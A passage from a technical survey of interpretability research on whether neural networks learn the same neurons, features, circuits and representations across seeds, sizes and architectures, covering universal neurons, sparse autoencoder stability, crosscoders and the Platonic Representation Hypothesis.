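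Gurnee and colleagues had expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret than others, and the neurons' activations were consistent with this. Most universal neurons are inactive on most tokens and respond very strongly to a few, as a neuron with a single specific meaning would. In other neurons, the values before the nonlinearity tend to follow a bell curve. After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, the researchers wrote several hundred automated tests that label tokens by properties such as containing a digit. They then measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation each label explains. Most of the neurons they could classify fell into a few families.

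| Family | What the neuron responds to | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it (found for 18 of the 26 letters) | A subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0–2 |
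| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada or medical text | Not tied to one depth |

Other neurons are easier to understand from their effect on the output. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while others lower it. In all five copies, neurons that raise probabilities become common after about the middle of the network, and neurons that lower them are more common near the end. This pattern is also evidence of universality, and it doesn't depend on pairing neurons or on the 0.5 threshold. One neuron in the last layer hardly changes how the model ranks possible next tokens, but when Gurnee and colleagues artificially increased its activation, the model's predictions became less certain.

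The evidence that universal neurons have clear meanings is still indirect. It consists of activation statistics and labels that researchers devised after looking at the neurons. The 1,253 neurons also represent fewer than 1,253 features, because some of them overlap. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text, and many near-duplicates for single words.

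Nandan and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the predictions substantially, most of all for neurons in the first layer. They also report that removing all the non-universal neurons had very little effect. If so, about 94% of the model's neurons are nearly dispensable, which is hard to believe because training pushes a model to use its capacity. Their description of the method mentions only "control" neurons, so they may have removed only some of the non-universal ones. The evidence that universal neurons matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rest are dispensable.

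### Larger models from different families

GPT-2 small had a larger share of universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, and Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether the number of universal neurons falls as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that larger models have more universal neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. They compared language models of up to 30 billion parameters from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5), which differ in maker and training data as well as random seed. They also compared vision models of up to 5 billion parameters.

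Dravid and colleagues counted two neurons as a match, which they call Rosetta Neurons, if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the other model. They set no minimum correlation, so these counts can't be compared with the GPT-2 percentages, and chance matches are a serious concern. In a table of random, independent scores for two networks with N neurons each, any given score is the highest in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2N − 1). The table has N² scores, so about half the neurons would match by chance. Real activations aren't independent, and the same procedure found few matches in untrained networks. The number of matches didn't grow systematically with size in those networks, or in trained networks when the researchers scrambled which inputs corresponded.

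In trained networks, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, for example, a fiftyfold increase from 40,000 neurons to 2 million multiplies the number of matches by about 10, so the share of neurons that match falls to about a fifth of what it was.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for neurons. Rank the features by how much they help the network predict, and suppose that the feature of rank r has importance r^(−β), with β above 1. Let sᵣ measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The total of all the sᵣ can't exceed a budget proportional to N, the number of neurons, and they assume that training makes the best use of it by maximising

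Σᵣ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ)

The logarithm means that making a clean neuron even cleaner brings less and less benefit. The best allocation is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features more important than some cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest, which stay mixed together. Adding these up gives a total of roughly r₀^β/(β − 1), so r₀ has to grow as N^(1/β). An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The model assumes a power law for importance, so getting a power law out of it isn't much of a test.

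It does, however, predict that as N grows, r₀ grows and every feature already inside the cutoff gets a cleaner neuron. Dravid and colleagues found signs of this in both language and vision models. In larger language models, the output weights of matched neurons concentrated on fewer tokens, while those of other neurons stayed unselective. For vision models, they used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether the 20 images that most activate a neuron share one visual feature. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for the others.

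Larger models also had more matched neurons that respond to code and mathematics. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds so selectively to JavaScript that Dravid and colleagues used it alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen functions, was 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responds to JavaScript but has no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random choice. This comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, so it illustrates the trend but doesn't establish its size.

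*Complete or Sparse* (2026) also links clear meaning to recurrence, using an automatic score for how selectively a neuron responds. Neurons with higher scores had closer counterparts in all 12 directed pairings of four image networks. The relationship was weaker among three language models. It was also positive for neurons recorded in the visual cortex of two macaques. This is a tendency across many neurons, so a particular neuron with a clear meaning may not recur.

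All the language-model counts from GPT-2 onward concern neurons that apply a nonlinear function to their own total. Transformers also have a residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Its coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi gives no reason to expect them to match. De Varda and colleagues measured the small advantage over random rotation in these coordinates. Two Pythia models that differ only in seed and data order matched better than other pairs, but rotation reduced their match by about as much as it did for models from different families. Most of the advantage arises during training. In other Pythia models, it averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end, and it grew most after about the first 60 billion tokens. The best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find matched far better than the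 original coordinates.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that features in the residual stream recur across seeds only up to a rotation. Its evidence comes from a two-layer transformer and the 70-million-parameter Pythia. If so, a direction found in one model has no known meaning in another until someone works out the rotation between them. The figures from de Varda and colleagues suggest that this is nearly but not exactly true.

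### One algorithm with different choices inside it

Nobody can write down everything a language model computes. Small networks trained on arithmetic are simple enough that researchers can compare whole algorithms, which is what Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, did. Their starting point was an earlier analysis of addition with remainders. On a clock with 12 numbers, the method works like this:

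1. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle k·a·30°. The whole number k is called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers are in clock order, and with k = 5 each step covers 150°.
2. From the points for a and b, the hidden layer computes the sine and cosine of k·(a + b)·30°. This takes multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, and the ReLU neurons approximate it.
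3. The output layer gives every possible answer c the score cos(k·(a + b − c)·30°). The score is 1 when c is correct.

For 8 + 6 and k = 1, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A network can reduce the risk by using several frequencies and adding their scores. At k = 5, the answer 2 again scores 1 but 3 scores −0.87. The totals are then 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours, and 1 for the closest competitors, 0 and 4. (The dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms is about step 2.)

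The networks in the earlier analysis worked with 113 numbers. Because 113 is prime, their algorithm can use any of 56 frequencies. If one network uses a few of these and another uses a few others, they still run the same algorithm. But a neuron that follows a cosine at one frequency is uncorrelated, across all 113 numbers, with a neuron that follows a cosine at another. Someone who only paired neurons would therefore conclude that the networks had nothing in common.

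Chughtai and colleagues generalised the method to other groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. An example is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where the task is to find the single reordering that has the same effect as two in succession. Matrices replace angles, and multiplying two matrices combines the operations they represent. Mathematicians know all the basic systems of matrices that work this way for any finite group. For five objects there are six, excluding a trivial one. The simplest records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The others use 4 × 4, 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 matrices.

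They analyzed one network in detail and found that it used the even–odd system and one of the 4 × 4 systems. When they removed the products of the 4 × 4 matrices from the hidden layer, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the part of the output that neither system explained made no difference. They also tested two network designs on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same general algorithm every time.

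Networks varied in which systems they learned, though. In 50 runs on the five-object task with the same design and data, most networks learned two systems, usually the even–odd one and a particular 4 × 4 one, but some learned different systems or more than two. None learned the 6 × 6 system. Simplicity explains only part of this, because networks often learned 5 × 5 systems and favoured one of the two 4 × 4 systems even though the other performs better for the same total size of weights. The even–odd system consistently appeared first in training, probably because it is easy to learn, but the others appeared in no fixed order.

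Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, where networks follow common principles but differ in which features and circuits they build, and against strong universality, where every similar training run produces the same ones. The distinction depends on how abstractly one describes an algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the seemingly different solutions to addition with remainders are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to that theorem, several remainders can together identify a number. Among the numbers 0 to 11, for example, only 2 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. In their account, each neuron is active only on a set of numbers that approximately share a remainder, and the network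 combines information from several such sets. They find this in both transformers and simpler networks, and the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible values. Separate training runs can share this method and still use different frequencies.

### Circuits in language models

Language may allow networks less freedom than arithmetic, where many frequencies work equally well, but language models can also reach the same result in several ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies induction circuits, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A three-layer transformer can implement three versions of this circuit, and the experiment trained models from several thousand random seeds to find out how the version they learn depends on the starting weights.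 It identified the learned version by keeping one version at a time and measuring how well the model still predicted. Because training could adjust only seven numbers, the experiment is weak evidence about how often full-size models diverge in the same way.

Comparing circuits across full language models is harder because the search for a circuit is itself unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran an automatic circuit search three times on the same Pythia models for each of five word-frequency ranges. Of the connections found for only one range, 87–89% appeared in just one of the three searches, while 60–82% of those found for all five ranges appeared in all three. Running one search on each of two models could therefore show many differences even if the models were identical. Studies that compare circuits between seeds need to repeat the search within each model first.

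Researchers need to repeat the training even if they repeat the search. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where a circuit that looks like a discovery about the disease could be an accident of one training run. Training runs look more alike at a coarser level. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by how they affect a small language model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. The maps for four seeds had very similar overall shapes, with some differences that the paper doesn't explain.

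### Same test score, different behaviour

Training runs can differ in ways that matter but that the usual tests don't reveal. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one pretrained copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained it 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples, which is a smaller change than using a new seed for all of training.

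On new examples of the same kind as the training data, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap the subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. They think many solutions fit the training data equally well, and small chance differences between runs determine which one each run reaches.

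They didn't examine the neurons of these models, but later work found that the differences go beyond the outputs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that rely on the shortcut and those that use sentence structure lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, and the loss rises along any simple path between the two basins. Studies that match neurons on ordinary text could miss such differences, because a feature for word overlap and one for sentence structure will be active on mostly the same examples.

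BERT is small and old, and some of this variation may shrink in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models' next-token predictions differ between seeds over the course of training. The predictions first become more similar, then diverge sharply, and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smallest never do. Models also agree more on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words. But the study measured average agreement on ordinary text, where the copies of BERT also agreed, so it doesn't show whether larger models would agree about the doctor and the lawyer.

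## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in different models?

Only 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium counted as universal. But the share of universal features could be much larger, because two copies of a model can spread the same feature over different groups of polysemantic neurons. Researchers therefore began comparing the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) trained SAEs on two one-layer language models and found pairs of features, one from each model, that activated on the same concepts. Later studies compared larger models, and models with less in common.

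### Pairing features between language models

Lan and colleagues compared how features are arranged relative to one another in different models. Even if two models represent "Monday" with unrelated directions, "Monday" might be close to "Tuesday" in both. For the feature pairs that passed their filters, they used SVCCA to measure whether one model's arrangement is roughly a linear transformation of the other's. The score was 0.70 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, both Google models, compared with an average of 0.009 when the same features were paired at random.

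A stricter measure gave a much lower score. Lan and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of features in each model and correlated the two sets of distances. For the same two layers, the correlation was 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairings. The two models arrange their features in broadly similar ways, but knowing which features are close together in one gives only a rough idea of which are close in the other. Results for single topics varied. In a pair of Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 by chance. In a pair of Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, which is not clearly better than the chance score of 0.17. The models in each pair came from the same family, so they had similar designs and probably shared much of their training data.

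Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the same text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features for each layer of each model and ran a million tokens through both models. For every Pythia feature, they then found the most correlated Mamba feature in any layer. The average correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.29 for neurons, and more than a quarter of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95.

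They also repeated the search with less difference between the two sides, and with a random SAE of the same size and sparsity.

| What differs between the two sides | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the training of the SAEs | 0.81 |
| The SAEs and the model's seed | 0.73 |
| The SAEs and the model's architecture | 0.68 |
| One side is a random SAE | Almost always below 0.2 |

Two SAEs trained on the same model fall 0.19 short of a perfect match. The gap grows by 0.08 when the SAEs are trained on models with different seeds, and by only another 0.04 when the models also have different architectures. If these effects are additive, about 60% of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

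The correlations also depend on the kind of feature. Those close to 1 mostly belong to very simple features, which activate on a single word, letter or punctuation mark. Any model of English can use these, so they raise the average without providing much evidence that models share abstract concepts. Features with a broader theme usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when they seem to mean the same thing, because the two models respond most strongly to different examples of the theme. For instance, a feature for kinds of written works in Pythia had a correlation of about 0.36 with its counterpart in Mamba, which responds to words for books, videos and events. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues found no feature that they could confidently call specific to one architecture.

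Wang and colleagues then compared the two models' induction circuits, which predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. In a transformer, one attention head gives each token information about the token before it, and a second head uses this to find the token that followed the earlier "Harry". To find the equivalent in Mamba, they ran the model on one sequence and on a copy with a different second word. They replaced selected activations from the first run with those from the second and measured how far the score of the correct word fell. Layer 17 of 24 mattered most. A step in that layer that mixes neighbouring tokens combines "Harry" with "Potter", but it stores the result one position late, at the token after "Potter". They don't know why. Both models store a token together with its predecessor and look it up later, so they follow the same algorithm using different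 components. However, this is only one circuit, and Wang and colleagues judged the similarity by eye.

### The same model can give two different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied mismatches between SAEs of the same model in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order and only the SAEs' starting weights different. They then paired the features one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones), once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

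SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Training more SAEs on the Pythia layer only slowly increased the proportion of features found in more than one SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting its activity. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and was active on fragments inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia had no feature for country names in court citations.

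SAE stability depends heavily on design. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature values for each token. SAEs with a sparsity penalty, like those in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, shared more features. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of features recurred in such SAEs on GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries. Overlap falls as the dictionary grows and as more features are active at once, and rises with longer training. Wang and colleagues also searched every layer for matches, which makes good ones easier to find.

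A low match between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two SAEs trained on the same model match. Suppose 30% of the features in model A's dictionary have a counterpart in model B's. If a second SAE trained on A would also share only 30% of the first one's features, the comparison is no evidence that the models differ. Training a second SAE on each model is therefore the minimum control, but few comparisons include this control.

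Two SAEs can also match well because their training started from the same random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. If entry 500 starts with the same direction in two SAEs and training changes it only a little, the two entries will be similar whatever the layers contain. Paulo and Belrose think that an earlier report of good matches between neighbouring layers of these models probably depended on the shared seed. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope when they found a score of 0.70 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The effect is probably smaller there, because the two models' layers have different widths and their SAEs can't start from identical directions. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would show whether the shared seed raised the score.

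Lan and colleagues checked that trained models match each other better than they match a randomised one. Only about 1% of pairs passed their filters when one SAE came from a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, compared with 2–4% when both models were trained. The SAEs in this comparison were trained on just 100 million tokens, and even the 2–4% is far below the usual 10–30%. The gap due to randomising the model is therefore much smaller than the gap between 1% and the usual range.

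### Is there a correct dictionary to find?

Better training can fix this only if there is a correct dictionary that all the SAEs could learn. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a set of features as canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature is made of smaller ones).

Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE finds a complete set of features by training SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small and adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had this information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features, and adding features of this kind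 tended to improve the reconstruction. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and larger SAEs kept adding new features across the sizes tested.

Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, so that a blue square activates "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". Since SAE training rewards having few active features, the larger dictionary scores better, although it captures no new information and no longer has a separate feature for "blue".

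Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of them. The direction for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. To check that the breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

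This is good evidence that dictionary size affects how an SAE divides concepts into features, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 itself has no unit for Einstein. The parts account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and "Einstein" could lie near "scientist" and "German" even if the model doesn't build it from them. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical features exist and suggest choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task.

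Comparisons between models can be misleading if their SAEs divide the same representation differently. Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 using two types of SAE, one with 65,536 features and the other with 32,768. Only 7% of pairs passed the filters, and these scored 0.3. Because the two models are closely related, much of the difference may come from the SAEs. The same problem affects the natural abstraction hypothesis's subclaim that the pool of abstractions is discrete. If "blue square" can be one feature or two depending on the SAE, a list of SAE features cannot show which division is natural.

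### Common features and rare ones

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different random seed. They counted how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the other 95, treating two features as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

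Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The two groups also differed in meaning. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related words.

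An SAE comparison is most trustworthy for the features that contribute most to reconstruction. A safety researcher may still care about rare features, because a feature for unusual behaviour, such as deceiving a user, could be active on very few tokens and contribute little to the average reconstruction.

To explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues also simulated 100 true features in 32 dimensions, giving 80 of them unrelated directions and putting the other 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Their explanation is that many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, as with the rotated dog and car neurons, so each run settles on a different set.

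In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs well. But these features occupy far more than a plane. Their effective number of dimensions is about 60% of the layer's total, and any two subspaces that large overlap a good deal. The simulation shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

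Their comparison of SAE types shows how much the choice of method matters, even with a similar number of active features per token:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

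The most stable type of sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations least accurately. The trade-off between stability and accuracy isn't strict, though, because JumpReLU reconstructs them almost as well as TopK with about a third as many unstable features. More training data improves stability only up to a point. With TopK, the share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

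Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that good reconstruction doesn't mean an SAE's features have stabilized. They compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well, but only 2% of the features matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. They also prove that the features must eventually match if there is a single best dictionary and training gets close to it. The proof doesn't establish whether real models have a single best dictionary, which Leask and colleagues doubt.

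Researchers have proposed several ways to make SAEs more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most. After brief further training, the new SAE had few unstable features and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Other proposals tie the dictionary to examples from the data, or order the features so that the first few must reconstruct as much as possible.

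Always using the same seed would give consistent results, so a more consistent method helps only if it still distinguishes related models from unrelated ones. The stability measure of Gerasimov and colleagues passes a test of this kind, because the share of stable features collapsed when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Training one dictionary on several models

Another way to avoid the instability is to train a single dictionary for all the models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reports a dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision models. One was trained to classify labelled photographs (ViT), one to match images with text (SigLIP), and one on images alone (DinoV2). Features computed from one model's activations explained 59–77% of the variance in that model's activations and 25–45% of the variance in another model's. A sparse set of features from one model can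 therefore predict a substantial part of another's activations, but more than half of the variance remains unexplained.

More than a thousand features were active equally often in all three models. This is weak evidence that the features mean the same thing in each model, so the experiment also measured how often all three models activated a feature on the same patch of the same image. This was true of about 31% of activations among the 1,000 features that contributed most to the reconstruction, and 50–80% among the top 100.

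The paper also reports that a feature's importance correlates with how often it co-fires, at 0.63 for all features and 0.89 for those that co-fire more than 1,000 times. Part of this correlation arises because both measures grow with how often a feature is active. Suppose two features are equally strong when active and co-fire on the same share of their activations, but one is active ten times as often. That feature will have ten times as many co-firings and a hundred times the importance, since the importance measure squares the average activation. The percentages for the top 100 features are better evidence because they largely correct for this. Important features do seem to be more widely shared, as in GPT-2, where most of the contribution came from the stable features.

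Some features were active almost only in DinoV2. They responded to converging lines, tilted views, the top faces of boxes and other clues to depth. DinoV2 may have developed them because its training rewards similar representations for different crops and views of one image. These features suggest that the training objective affects which features a model has, as Bosch and colleagues would expect.

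Only 23–38% of the shared dictionary's features had a counterpart (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. The paper suggests that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. The low overlap could also be ordinary variation between SAEs, since SAEs trained separately on one language model disagree to a similar extent.

Different families of language models divide text into different tokens, which makes a shared dictionary harder to train. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) solved this by cutting the text into the shortest pieces that end at a token boundary in every model. They trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters from different makers (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). It explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, slightly less than the 83.1% explained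 by training a separate SAE for each model.

Their experiments also show that shared dictionaries can inflate agreement between models. Some methods select the active features for a piece of text jointly across models, so the features switch on together by design, and their activations correlate partly for that reason. An earlier method called SPARC had the highest correlations under joint selection, but fell behind SharedSAE when features were selected separately for each model. Under that stricter test, SharedSAE's correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between separately trained SAEs whose features were matched afterwards.

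If a description clearly fitted a feature in one model, it usually fitted in the others too, though automatic labelling gave only 17% of the shared features a description that clear in any model. Scores for how a feature affects the output were less consistent, with a correlation of only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share features more than they share the computations that use them.

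They also attached a new model, Qwen3.5-2B, to the finished dictionary by training only an encoder and a decoder for it. Three of every four blocks in Qwen3.5-2B use a different form of attention from the original four models, but its activations gave feature values that correlated at about 0.78 with theirs. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* did not report a similar test for vision models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which an SAE trained on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 was applied to OLMo without retraining. For 590 candidate features, the inputs that most activated each feature in different models had a median overlap of 57%. These are a small fraction of the dictionary's 32,768 features, so this figure may not be typical.

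In these experiments, each model gets an encoder trained to read the shared features out of its activations. The encoders' success on new text is therefore strong evidence that the models' activations contain the same information, but only suggestive evidence that the models divide it up in the same way or that an SAE trained on one model alone would find the same features.

### Features that seem to belong to one model

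*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use crosscoders to look for differences between models with different architectures. Previous work had compared models with their own fine-tuned versions.

They first checked that their crosscoder had aligned the two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and found the shared features closest to it. They then averaged the Qwen directions of those features, giving the closest features more weight. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. Since the Llama direction had not come from the crosscoder, this is fairly independent evidence that its shared features correspond across the two models.

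An ordinary crosscoder is poor at finding differences between models because training favours features that reduce the reconstruction error for both. In simulations with known concepts, the crosscoder learned the shared concepts before those that belonged to only one model. A dictionary that is too small or has had too little training will therefore exaggerate how much two models have in common. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had directions in Qwen, which were on average about an eighth as long as their directions in Llama.

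Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders that reserved some features for each model and prevented them from helping to reconstruct the other. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen, Qwen's reserved features included one for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Chinese Communist Party feature made Qwen defend the party's positions. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same two models found only a broad, less exclusive version of that feature. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a reserved feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and adjusting it could switch refusals on and off.

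But reserving features also guarantees that the method reports differences. If 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 features is reserved for one model or the other, at least 6,500 features will look exclusive even if the models are identical. In the simulations, the reserved features recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but also included more false positives, which matched either a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a difference is worse than checking a false positive. That tradeoff doesn't work for measuring universality, because every false positive makes the models look less alike.

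Reserved features and sparsity penalties can create false differences, and Wang and colleagues warn of another source. When both models have a feature for the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, a crosscoder may list two exclusive features instead of one shared feature.

To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction between them. They then added the direction to each model's activations and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. The reserved features scored as more exclusive than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. However, the test measures effects on behaviour, so a feature can score as exclusive even if both models have the related information. Llama's training data presumably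 includes many Chinese government statements, and the model may lack only a direction that makes it produce arguments for them. Running the same method on two models that differ only in random seed would show how many features it reports as exclusive when there is little difference to find.

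## Are larger models converging on one representation of the world?

Comparisons of sparse autoencoders depend on how each one splits a representation into features. Researchers can avoid this dependence by comparing whole representations, which also lets them compare models that take different kinds of input. This work has produced the boldest claim of universality so far.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows because both are partial records of the same events. A good enough model of either would have to represent the events themselves.

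### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by how much the nearest neighbours of each image overlapped from one model to another. Models that did well on many of 19 classification tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. But more than half of the 78 were small networks trained on dozens of different image collections, some synthetic, so the weak models may have differed partly because they learned from different images.

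In the better-known test, Huh and colleagues used the same measure, with 10 neighbours per item, to compare vision models given 1,024 Wikipedia images with language models given the captions. They scored every pair of layers and kept the best score.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, matched language models best, but the match weakened after further training to classify images.

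However, the scores were low, with a maximum of about 0.16. Chance gives 0.01 and identical neighbourhoods give 1, so the best-matched pair of models shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference. They also tried CKA, which compares similarities across the whole dataset, but found only a weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours because it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

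### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence:

- **Tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it.
- **Simplicity.** A large model could fit its data in many ways, but training favours simple solutions, and there are fewer of those.

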